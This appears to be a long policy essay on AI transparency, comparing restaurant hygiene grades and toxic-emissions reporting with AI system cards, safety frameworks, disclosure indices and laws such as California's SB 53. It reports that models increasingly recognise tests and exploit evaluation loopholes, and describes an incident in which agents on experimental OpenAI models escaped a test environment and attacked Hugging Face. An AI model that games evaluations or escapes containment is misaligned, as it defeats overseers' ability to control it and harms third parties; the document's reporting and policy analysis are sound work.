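Requiring restaurants to display their grades raised their scores by 4.4 points on average, or about 5%, while voluntary display raised them by 3.3 points. Restaurants improved almost as much when they could hide a bad grade, which seems to support the unravelling argument, although Jin and Leslie cautioned that restaurants in the voluntary cities may have been preparing for compulsory display.

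The revenue figures fit the theory less well. Before the cards, changes in a restaurant's hygiene score had no effect on its revenue. Under compulsory display, revenue rose by 5.7% at A restaurants and 0.7% at B restaurants, and fell by 1% at C restaurants. Under voluntary display, Jin and Leslie could not statistically distinguish the grades' effects. They suspected that customers did not realise display was optional, and took a missing card to mean that inspectors had not yet visited. If so, poor restaurants could pass for uninspected ones, just as the badly scoring chatbot makers passed for untested firms.

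Jin and Leslie's most famous finding, that compulsory grade cards cut hospital admissions for foodborne illness by 20%, has not held up. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader extended the hospital data from five years to 26 in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019). They found that a huge salmonella outbreak had hit southern California before the cards were introduced, and that admissions were falling from that peak anyway. When they applied the original method to other southern Californian counties, which had not changed their grading, they found the same apparent benefit.

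In a reply under the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their result but acknowledged that the decline was insignificant compared with the rest of southern California. A further response, *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, added two earlier years to their analysis, including the outbreak's 1994 peak, and found no evidence of an effect.

Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the scores or revenue, but the higher scores are harder to interpret without the hospital result, because Jin and Leslie had relied largely on the hospital data to show that kitchens really became cleaner. After the cards were introduced, an unusual number of restaurants scored exactly 90, probably because inspectors overlooked a violation when a restaurant was just short of an A. According to the Transparency Policy Project's summary, Daniel Ho's research also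 found grade inflation in San Diego and inconsistent scoring by inspectors in New York.

There is stronger evidence that customers respond to a clear, comparable format. *Digitizing Disclosure* describes an experiment with San Francisco and the review site Yelp. Posting hygiene scores on Yelp reduced purchase intentions at low-scoring restaurants by 12% relative to higher-scoring ones. A prominent alert on the pages of the worst restaurants reduced purchase intentions there by a further 9%, even though the scores were already posted.

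Voluntary display has also fallen short of full unravelling. *Incomplete Disclosure* (Bederson, Jin and colleagues, 2016) studied Maricopa County in Arizona, which let restaurants choose from 2011 whether to have their inspection grades posted online. Only 58% of inspections led to a posted grade, and many of the best restaurants were among those that declined, according to the American Economic Association. The paper's subtitle refers to "countersignaling", in which a seller shows confidence by choosing not to prove its quality. A famous AI developer might also think it has little to prove, so customers should be careful about assuming that a silent firm is hiding something.

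Disclosing restaurant hygiene is much easier than disclosing AI risk. A public inspector decides the grade on a hygiene card, and the diner who reads it is usually the person who would fall ill. AI has no comparable general safety score, and in firm-led transparency the firm chooses most of what to measure. A letter grade for chatbots would be easy to read, but it might mislead schools if the tests behind it were poor or if developers trained their models to pass them.

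### Toxic emissions and Responsible Care

Since 1987, American factories have had to report their emissions of listed toxic chemicals to the government's Toxics Release Inventory. The duty applies to plants with at least ten full-time employees that make or process 25,000 pounds of a listed chemical a year, or use more than 10,000 pounds. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, found that the chemical industry's total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly 50% between 1987 and 1996. The inventory should not get credit for the whole decline, because the study did not compare reporting plants with plants that had no duty to report, and regulation and cleaner technology may also have reduced emissions.

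The inventory does show how useful a common format can be to outsiders. King and Lenox could weight each chemical by its toxicity and compare a plant's emissions with those expected for its size and type of production. But the inventory omits production volumes, so they had to estimate each plant's size from employee numbers in a commercial database. AI disclosures could easily have the same gap. A developer that reported 40 leaks of personal data would tell schools little unless it also said how many people used the product and how often.

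King and Lenox used the data to test Responsible Care, a voluntary programme that the main US chemical trade association set up in 1989. The public had turned against the industry after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The programme had ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices. Members set their own targets and assessed themselves each year, and their chief executives signed the results. The association did not require independent checks. It could expel persistent offenders but had never expelled a member for failing to meet the requirements.

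The codes prescribed activities rather than results. A firm could meet the requirement to keep reducing waste by redesigning its production process or just by using less office paper. Japan's AI guidelines have a similar weakness where they recommend appointing an accountable person or keeping logs, since a company can do both and still sell an unsafe chatbot.

King and Lenox followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms. Firms that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to join, perhaps because membership helped protect their reputations. Members then improved no faster than non-members, and in some of the statistical models they improved more slowly. This difference disappeared when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, so the study does not establish that the programme made members worse. They also noted that members might have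 reported their emissions more carefully than other firms and so looked dirtier than they were.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, studied 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and corrected statistically for the kinds of firm that chose to join Responsible Care. They too found no reduction in pollution compared with similar plants outside the programme. According to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, the programme required every member to obtain independent certification from 2005 onwards.

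King and Lenox contrasted the programme with self-regulation in American nuclear power, which the scholar Joseph Rees had judged highly successful. The industry's own institute inspected plants and could turn to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission if an operator would not cooperate. It twice gave the commission its assessment of a plant, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King later argued that effective programmes need outside pressure, from governments or campaign groups, and impartial checks on compliance.

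The comparison cannot prove that sanctions made the difference, because the nuclear industry also had fewer companies than the chemical industry, and regulation reduced competition among nuclear companies. The most capable AI models come from a few developers too, which might make self-regulation easier, but those developers compete hard with one another. Japan's AI Promotion Act also gives officials no power to order a shutdown, although governments elsewhere can escalate from asking questions to imposing penalties or ordering withdrawal from the market.

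## What AI firms publish and how complete it is

Before signing a contract with a leading developer, the tutoring company can read a great deal about the model it plans to build on. Large developers commonly publish test results for new models, a policy on severe risks, and rules on what customers may do. These documents usually include a fair amount about what the developer chose to test and how it plans to respond to bad results, but much less about what went into the model, how people use it, and what happens as a result.

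### System cards

A system card, which some firms call a model card, is a report that a developer publishes with a model to describe its abilities, tests, risks and safeguards. The tutoring company would read it to learn, for example, how often the model gives harmful advice or what the developer already knows the model does badly.

When OpenAI released its Astra model in September 2026, it announced that the model had reached a "critical" threshold for cybersecurity and that only trusted testers would have its most powerful capabilities in that area at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Customers can learn from this that OpenAI tested the model's hacking ability and restricted access because the result crossed OpenAI's own threshold. To judge whether the restriction was enough, they would also need to know which tests OpenAI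 ran, how hard its testers tried to draw out the model's abilities, and how often the safeguards fail.

A "critical" rating can also help the developer. Axios noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public, and had to persuade investors that they were growing fast while assuring governments that their models were safe. A warning that a model is alarmingly good at hacking helps with both. Such a warning therefore differs from the unflattering facts in Grossman's theory, and firms will probably issue it more readily than they would admit that a chatbot gives children bad advice.

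*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) examined what 13 companies disclosed about their flagship models. Twelve published tests of what their models could do. Only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested for risks before release and published the results at release. Three published evidence of how well their safeguards worked, and only IBM released the code and prompts that outsiders would need to repeat its risk tests. None adequately disclosed how much its test questions overlapped with its training data. Such overlap can make a model look more capable or safer than it is.

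Even a complete and honest card can understate the danger. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) noted that models now more commonly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. A developer might therefore honestly report a good result for a model that behaves differently once customers have it.

### Safety frameworks

A system card covers one model, while a safety framework is the developer's standing policy on severe risks. Frameworks usually centre on if-then rules. For example, if tests show that a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, the developer might commit to blocking such requests and protecting the model against theft before releasing it. Frameworks also tend to cover when the developer will run tests, who will oversee the process and how the policy can change, according to *Common Elements of Frontier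 AI Safety Policies*. Bengio and colleagues reported that twelve companies published or updated a framework in 2025. Several released models with additional safeguards that year because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices with biological weapons, so the reasoning behind these rules does affect what firms do.

Readers usually cannot tell from what firms publish whether a particular test result would trigger a particular response. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that most firms used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development. Many defined their thresholds with words such as "severe", without measurable conditions. It is also often unclear who decides. The Future of Life Institute, which grades nine companies in its *AI Safety Index*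 (2026), could not establish which body inside Google DeepMind could halt a release independently of the executives. It also urged OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to override the company's Safety Advisory Group.

Frameworks also change often. Besides its main policy, Anthropic publishes a Frontier Compliance Framework, and the July 2026 version lists earlier changes. In March, Anthropic revised its risk tiers in all four categories of severe risk. In June and again in July, it revised the threshold for models that can automate AI research. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of undisclosed changes to safety frameworks, records that the three previous versions were missing from Anthropic's portal. Without those versions to compare, someone reading the list there can see that the threshold changed but can't tell whether it became stricter or looser.

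### Usage reports and the Hiroshima answers

Some developers also report on how people use their models after release. Anthropic has published findings from a million consumer conversations with its Claude models, along with an analysis of the economic tasks people use them for. OpenAI regularly describes malicious uses of its systems that it has disrupted. These reports are valuable because almost nobody else has this information, and governments need it to monitor AI use.

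AI firms' reports, like the toxic emissions inventory, lack information on volume. No company in the transparency index gave detailed figures on how much people used its flagship model. A misuse report can also cover only the misuse that the firm noticed and chose to describe.

Firms that sell to other businesses may not have the figures. IBM and Writer, which makes AI for companies, told Wan and colleagues that they lacked information from the businesses deploying their models about how intensively people used the models and for what. In the tutoring example, the developer may not know how many children are talking to its model.

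Developers that follow the G7's Hiroshima code can also answer a set of questions from the OECD, which publishes the replies. The questions are about how the organisation manages risk, so the tutoring company would learn about the developer's general practices but little about how a specific model performed. Every firm answers the same questions, which makes the replies easier to compare. In September 2025 the OECD brought them together in a report that the Future of Life Institute called one of the first comparative views of firms' governance and risk management. But the replies are self-reported, and the institute's index tracks only whether a company submitted them.

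### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The most detailed measure of disclosure is the index by Wan and colleagues, who are mostly at American universities. It has 100 indicators, each worth one point. Thirty-four cover the resources used to build the model, such as data, labour and computing power; 30 cover the model itself; and 36 cover its distribution, use and effects.

The researchers contacted 23 companies and scored 13. Seven of the 13 submitted reports on their own practices. For the other six, the researchers searched public documents with help from an AI agent, which found relevant facts they had missed. Two researchers scored each company on each indicator and agreed 89% of the time. The companies could then contest their results or clarify what they had disclosed, which raised their scores by almost ten points on average.

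The average final score was about 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14. Firms did worst at disclosing the properties of their training data, such as its size and languages, earning 15% of the available points. They earned 25% on usage data, 26% on computing power and 29% on the model's impact. They did much better on matters such as acceptable-use policies, where they earned 69%. Those policies also protect the firm by shifting some responsibility to the customer.

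Anthropic and OpenAI had almost the same pattern of scores. Each earned 60% of the points for risks and 80% for safeguards, but none for computing power or the properties of their data. Wan and colleagues suggested that copyright lawsuits discourage firms from describing their data and that firms see computing power as a competitive advantage. The theory of disclosure would predict both problems, legal exposure and trade secrets.

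IBM earned every point for disclosing the resources behind its model, so firms that keep this information secret are clearly choosing to. Disclosure may be less risky for IBM than for others, though. IBM reported that one of its Granite models cost about $10 million to build. Firms disclosed the least about computing power for the models that outside researchers believe used the most, and those firms presumably have more to lose.

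The three highest scorers (IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs) all sell mainly to businesses. This roughly fits the idea that business customers ask harder questions than consumers do, although Amazon, which the researchers also classed as focused on businesses, scored only 39. Five of the largest developers ranked in the middle. The researchers attributed this to the companies wanting to avoid a low ranking but gaining little from a high one. If so, unravelling stops early, as it did in the chatbot example once disclosure had a cost.

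The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell sharply in 2025. Part of the fall came from changes in how the score was measured. Only nine indicators stayed the same, 55 were new, and the researchers made several of the others stricter. Fewer companies took part as well. Fourteen had submitted reports in 2024, and one of those that declined in 2025 said its team was too busy. The score of Mistral, a French developer, fell by 37 points in a year when it submitted no report.

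Some of the decline is real. Meta lost 29 points even though it submitted a report. AI21 Labs, one of the top three, disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025.

A high score means that a company discloses a lot, not that its model is safe. A company earns the point for publishing its risk tests even if the model did badly in them. For some indicators, it can earn the point by explaining that it doesn't have the information and naming the business that does. IBM's 95 gives the tutoring company good reason to expect straight answers from IBM, but it is no evidence that IBM's model would respond better to a distressed teenager than a model from a company that scored 40.

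### Rating the promises

Other researchers have compared what firms promised with what they disclosed. Beginning in 2023, 16 AI companies made voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. One was to protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy. A study by Wang and colleagues, which Wan and colleagues cite, found less public evidence for this commitment than for any other. Eleven of the 16 companies had published nothing about it by the end of 2024.

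Outsiders could not check whether the 11 had kept their word, but a firm can guard its weights well without telling anyone, so the finding doesn't show that they broke it. A year later, eight of the 13 companies in the transparency index described their measures against theft, some of them because they were asked to for the index. The two groups of companies differ, so the comparison is an imperfect measure of progress, but it suggests that some firms had kept quiet only because nobody had pressed them. Anthropic and Google disclosed their measures, although they had cited security as a reason for withholding other information. Their disclosures make it harder to argue that a general description of security practices would help thieves.

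Stelling and colleagues at the French nonprofit SaferAI rated the safety frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each criterion, a framework could score from 0%, if it did not mention the subject, to 100%. Four equally weighted groups of criteria covered identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. One researcher did the first scoring for each group, and two others reviewed all the scores.

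Anthropic scored highest at 34%, OpenAI scored 33%, and Cohere, a Canadian developer, scored lowest at 8%. The median score was 18%. No company had a convincing process for discovering kinds of risk it had not already thought of, and none scored above 25% for defining how much risk it would accept.

The benchmark is deliberately demanding, and a young industry was bound to score badly against the standards of nuclear power. It may be fairer to compare AI companies with each other. A company that matched the best-scoring company on each criterion would have scored 51%, nearly three times the median. The gap was widest in governance, where it would have scored 75% against a median of 20%. The industry's youth is a poor excuse for lacking a risk officer or internal auditors, since neither requires a scientific breakthrough.

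The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce extreme risks from AI, assesses firms more broadly. Its staff gathered evidence up to June 2026 on 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts then graded the firms, each choosing how to weight the indicators. Anthropic received the best overall grade, a C+. OpenAI's grade fell from C+ to C and xAI's from D to F in the half-year since the previous edition.

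| Company | Stelling and colleagues: safety framework, 2025 | Future of Life Institute: safety framework, 2026 | Information sharing, 2026 | Existential safety, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B- | B+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | B- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | B- | D |
| Meta | 21% | C- | D+ | F |
| xAI | 16% | D | D | F |

The last two columns show most clearly that disclosure and safety differ. "Existential safety" covers a company's plans and research for keeping control of AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. The experts judged Anthropic fairly good at informing the public but poorly prepared for losing control of such AI, the most serious risk it tells the public about.

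Both ratings have limits that the league table does not show. SaferAI scored only the text of the frameworks, so a careful firm with a brief document scores lower than a firm that breaks detailed promises. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. The institute's grade for information sharing depends partly on whether a firm answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely. A firm that disclosed everything could therefore still lose marks for disagreeing with that call.

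The two ratings are not fully independent, because the Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and evidence to grade frameworks. Even so, they rank Google DeepMind and Meta in opposite orders. Neither set of raters could observe the companies' internal practices. Reviewers for the previous edition of the institute's index, *AI Safety Index* (2025), nevertheless thought there was a persistent gap between companies' published frameworks and what they did. Testing from outside whether companies follow their frameworks is a separate problem from judging the quality of the documents.

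### Whether voluntary promises last

A firm can change or break a voluntary commitment whenever it likes. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, AI companies committed to publish safety frameworks, but Stelling and colleagues found that six of the companies, including Mistral, had not done so. xAI put specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities in a draft framework, then removed them from the final version of August 2025. In July, it had released Grok 4, whose hacking abilities exceeded the draft's thresholds. It released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had committed to sharing its test results.

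Anthropic's policy change in February 2026 matters more because its framework was the best rated in the industry. Version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy dropped a commitment to pause unilaterally if its safeguards did not keep up with its models' capabilities. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or abandoned similar pledges, and some of the four firms now make a pause conditional on what their competitors do.

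Anthropic has since endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, but only if well-resourced developers in several countries, including the United States and China, stop at the same time on identical terms that everyone can verify. The reason for this condition is that if one careful company stopped alone, its rivals would carry on, and less careful firms might produce equally dangerous models slightly later. The company would also lose revenue, researchers and influence over how others behave.

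The institute's reviewers called the industry's retreat a "moving goalpost" and argued that it had undermined safety frameworks generally. The institute wants Anthropic to reverse the change. It also objects that the new calls for a joint pause don't specify what would trigger one, what would end it or who would decide. Stelling and colleagues had seen a related danger in frameworks that measured risk relative to competitors, since every firm could then justify lowering its standards by pointing to the others.

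Competition is a serious reason for a company not to pause alone, but it is a weaker defence of Anthropic's having promised to do so. Anthropic had rivals when it made the promise, and anyone who relied on it could reasonably assume that the company had taken them into account. If a pause depends on agreement between American and Chinese developers, outsiders also have very little to hold a single company to. But Anthropic published the change in its policy, and customers and governments are better off knowing that the promise is gone than relying on one the company no longer meant to keep.

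Five months later, the institute's panel still gave Anthropic's framework the highest grade of the nine companies, even though it had lost its most consequential promise. The institute also praised its commitment to third-party audits. California can now fine a large developer for breaking its own published framework. This may make promises last longer, but it also gives firms a reason to promise less.

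### Telling the government alone

Firms give officials some information that the public never sees, or sees only later and in outline. The public then has to trust both the firm's account and the government's judgment of it.

The most important recent case concerns the internet cryptography that keeps messages, payments and passwords secret. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) reported that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of it while testing unreleased models. The companies told the US government first and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. The government had first told the public about the discoveries three days before the joint statement.

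The companies did not name the affected algorithms, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They say the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer US standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers, so they advise organisations to switch to those standards faster. Both companies now plan to move their own systems by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

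The case for withholding the methods is strong because an attacker who had them could use them before banks, hospitals and governments replaced their vulnerable systems. The companies argued that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act, and publishing an attack would take away that time.

Anthropic acted differently when less was at stake. In July 2026 it published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, which describes two new attacks. One significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, and the other worked on a cut-down version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither affected any system in use. Withholding only the findings that would endanger people is a sensible rule, and it matches what security researchers have long done with software flaws.

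Withholding the dates is harder to justify. The companies said that they reported the weaknesses "promptly", and an outsider would need the dates to check that. They may have a good reason, since people might infer from a timeline how difficult the discovery was, but they did not give one.

Partial disclosure also caused confusion. On 2 December, three federal bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), announced that they saw no immediate and widespread threat. The same day, the NSA issued a separate notice calling the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". The statements may both be true, since a threat can be significant without being immediate, but Reuters could not immediately reconcile them, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). *The world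 is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that a week of conflicting warnings rattled markets before the government and the companies coordinated their statements. Bitcoin owners still could not tell whether the weaknesses affect the type of mathematics that protects the currency.

The joint statement mentions no government except that of the United States, although every country's banks and ministries depend on internet cryptography. This is an awkward precedent for a country like Japan, which relies on asking firms to cooperate. Japanese officials can send a developer questions about its models, but they would not have known to ask about a flaw that only two American companies and the US government knew about.

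## Laws that require firms to publish their safety practices

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and tell the truth about it. This removes much of the freedom that developers have under voluntary frameworks. But developers still write most of the content, and the laws set no standard for how safe a model has to be.

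### What California's law requires

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The AGORA database of AI laws reproduces the text as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

The law covers frontier models, meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning. A company counts as a frontier developer only if it has used, or intends to use, that much computing power itself, so the tutoring company, which only retrains another firm's model, would have no duties under SB 53. Most of the duties fall on "large" frontier developers, whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* put the number of such companies at about five to eight, including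 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft.

The law also covers only catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things: given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evaded the control of its developer or user. A chatbot that leaked pupils' addresses or encouraged a child to harm himself would fall outside this definition.

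Each large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework that describes its approach to ten subjects. These include the thresholds at which a model's abilities become dangerous, the safeguards tied to those thresholds, the security of model weights, and the risks of using a model inside the company. The developer chooses the thresholds and safeguards. It must describe how it uses outside assessors but does not have to hire any.

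The developer must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days. The law does not expressly require the developer to keep the old version online, so readers may still struggle to see what changed, as they do where versions are missing from Anthropic's portal.

When a developer releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must publish a transparency report. A smaller frontier developer only has to give basic facts, such as the release date, the languages the model supports, its intended uses and a way to contact the company. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the role of any outside evaluators, and any other steps it took to follow its framework. A system card that contains this information meets the requirement.

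A developer may use a powerful model internally long before releasing it. SB 53 therefore requires large developers to send the California Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets. The public does not see these summaries, which are exempt from the state's public records law.

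Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. During that time, investigators can demand the text if they suspect that a company removed something because it was embarrassing.

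SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from a frontier model or about how the developer manages that risk. For large developers, the ban extends to statements about whether they are following their frameworks. Because the ban is not limited to official filings, it should also cover blog posts. It exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time.

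The attorney general can sue for penalties of up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity, according to *California's SB 53*, a summary by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank. The maximum penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large, and it would be negligible for Google. The law also protects whistleblowers and requires developers to report the most serious incidents to the state.

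### New York and the European Union

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, that version would have banned the release of models that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December after negotiating amendments that removed the ban, brought the rest close to SB 53 and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that will assess large developers and report every year.

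The laws of California, New York and Illinois are now nearly identical in their definitions, duties and enforcement, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. The main exception is that only Illinois requires independent audits, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine explains in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

The EU's AI Act places legal duties on developers of general-purpose models. Developers can show that they meet these duties by following a voluntary code of practice that the European Commission published in July 2025. Meta refused to sign the code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, but both companies must still obey the Act.

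Under the code's documentation chapter, a developer fills in a standard form about its model's design, training data, computing power and energy use. The developer gives some of this information to businesses that build on the model, and gives regulators the rest if they ask. If the tutoring company sold its chatbot in Europe, it would receive information that SB 53 does not require developers to share with it. The form is not public, but the Act separately requires developers to publish a summary of their training data.

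The safety chapter applies to the most capable models. Developers give the Commission's AI Office their frameworks and a report on each model. They only have to publish summaries, and only as far as needed to assess or reduce serious risks. Regulators in Europe therefore receive more information than those in California, but the public is entitled to less.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act as amended | EU: AI Act and code of practice |
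|---|---|---|---|
| Main threshold for safety duties | 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | The same | 10²⁵ operations, or designation by the Commission |
| Safety framework | Public, with redactions | Public, with redactions | Goes to regulators; public summary where necessary |
| Risk report on each model | Public summary at release | Public summary at release | Goes to regulators; public summary where necessary |
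| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The EU's rules also cover a wider range of harm, including large-scale manipulation, violations of rights and disruption of infrastructure. *Toward a Federal Framework*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies' comparison of nine sets of rules, noted that the American laws all use high thresholds for deaths or damage.

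### The argument for "trust but verify"

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 53 after Newsom vetoed his stricter bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely and to undergo annual independent audits. When he vetoed it, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice. They published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) the following June, and Wiener rewrote SB 53 to reflect it. He credited the report's "trust, but verify" approach in a July 2025 press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*.

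AI changes so quickly that a government that acts early may entrench rules that don't work, while one that waits may leave people exposed to serious harm. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi et al., 2026), a study of how to implement SB 53, presents the law as a way out of this dilemma. The law lets developers design their own safety practices, because they have most of the technical expertise, but requires them to disclose the evidence behind those practices. Government bodies can then check the companies' claims, and legislators can use what they learn to write better laws.

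Japan's Study Group also started from the gap between what firms and governments know, but it relied on firms to cooperate. The Californian experts were more suspicious of firms, citing tobacco and fossil fuel companies, which had evidence of their products' harms long before the public did. Because such a company is the best source of information and also has the strongest reason to hide it, the experts wanted independent checks as well as disclosure.

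The American Enterprise Institute is a think tank that generally favours light regulation, but its *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also called mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

However, SB 53 relies much more on trusting companies than on verifying what they say. The Center for Strategic and International Studies found that legislators added a requirement for outside evaluation in July 2025 but removed it before the final text. The remaining checks are mostly whistleblowing, incident reports and the attorney general's power to sue. Singer and colleagues, who support the law, think California still needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models and ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. One of them, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, has since joined Anthropic, and another now works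 at the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the companies' reports.

### The first year

By mid-2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published safety frameworks, which the Future of Life Institute graded. SB 53 deserves little credit for their publication, because the legislature itself noted that the major developers were publishing frameworks before it acted. The law added a legal duty to follow the frameworks, but it has not made them equally good, since the grades still varied widely.

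That duty gives companies a reason to be careful about which document the law covers. Anthropic wrote its Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and kept its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. If a court accepted this division, the state could fine Anthropic for breaking the framework but not the policy, which contained the pledge to pause that Anthropic dropped. Anthropic would still have to avoid misleading the public about either document.

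The Midas Project, a watchdog group, has twice accused OpenAI of breaching the law. In February 2026, it objected to the release of GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI was treating as highly capable at hacking. The group read OpenAI's framework as requiring extra safeguards against misbehavior by any model with that level of hacking ability. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work alone for long periods. That may well be true, but a company that writes an ambiguous rule can later choose the reading that suits it, and an outsider will struggle to prove that it broke the rule.

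The second, simpler accusation concerned risk assessments that OpenAI had committed to publishing, including one for loss of control. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the Midas Project could not find them when the company released its Astra models in September. SB 53 required OpenAI to summarise at release any of these assessments it had carried out, and if it had skipped any that its framework called for, it broke its framework. An official could establish the facts by asking for the documents, which makes a specific promise much easier to enforce than a vague one.

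The law's narrow scope mattered more in July 2026, when hundreds of agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and data. The attack lasted about two and a half days. State officials decided that the attack fell below SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The duty to publish a transparency report did not apply either, because it covers models that a company releases, and these were still in testing. Wiener told Pho that Newsom should have signed the original bill.

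California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September. He then subpoenaed OpenAI, as Duball reported in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, and sued the company in November. The title page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance but not SB 53. The older laws suit his aims because they let a court order a company to change its practices, whereas SB 53 offers only fines.

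The conduct Bonta alleges nevertheless resembles what SB 53 forbids. He alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested models under strict control while it ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped, and that it broke its own internal policies. No court has tested these claims yet. In August, OpenAI announced that it was isolating its test environments further, restricting internet access and spending more on monitoring its models' reasoning, according to San Jose Inside's *'Autonomous' Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI* (2026).

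According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That number would help people judge whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, but SB 53 did not require the company to publish it. Bonta also complains that OpenAI answered his subpoenas mainly with public information and heavily edited messages.

In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). Constantin wrote in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026) that this was a reversal because the company had opposed the law, but Brookings recorded no opposition from OpenAI.

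On 7 December, Californian legislators introduced several bills that go further. Mowshowitz (2026) supports two of them in *RTFB* and describes AB 1 as bringing SB 53 closer to what it should have been. SB 27 would limit the share of computing power that developers spend on AI research and make them wait before using new models for that research. It would therefore regulate what developers do, which SB 53 mostly avoids.

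### Objections to mandated disclosure

Under SB 53, a company can write weak safety commitments and comply by meeting them. Suppose one developer promises to test for five dangers and tests for four, while another promises to test for two and does. Only the first has broken the law, although its model is probably the better understood. This gives both companies a reason to promise less the next year.

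The law does limit this. A framework has to address all ten subjects, a company has to explain any material change, and outsiders can compare one framework with another. But these constraints depend on someone caring about the comparison. The frameworks to which Stelling and colleagues gave such low scores were already public, so publication alone had not produced high standards. The politics are also discouraging. The Center for Strategic and International Studies observed that modest bills mirroring industry practice became law, while the strictest ones failed.

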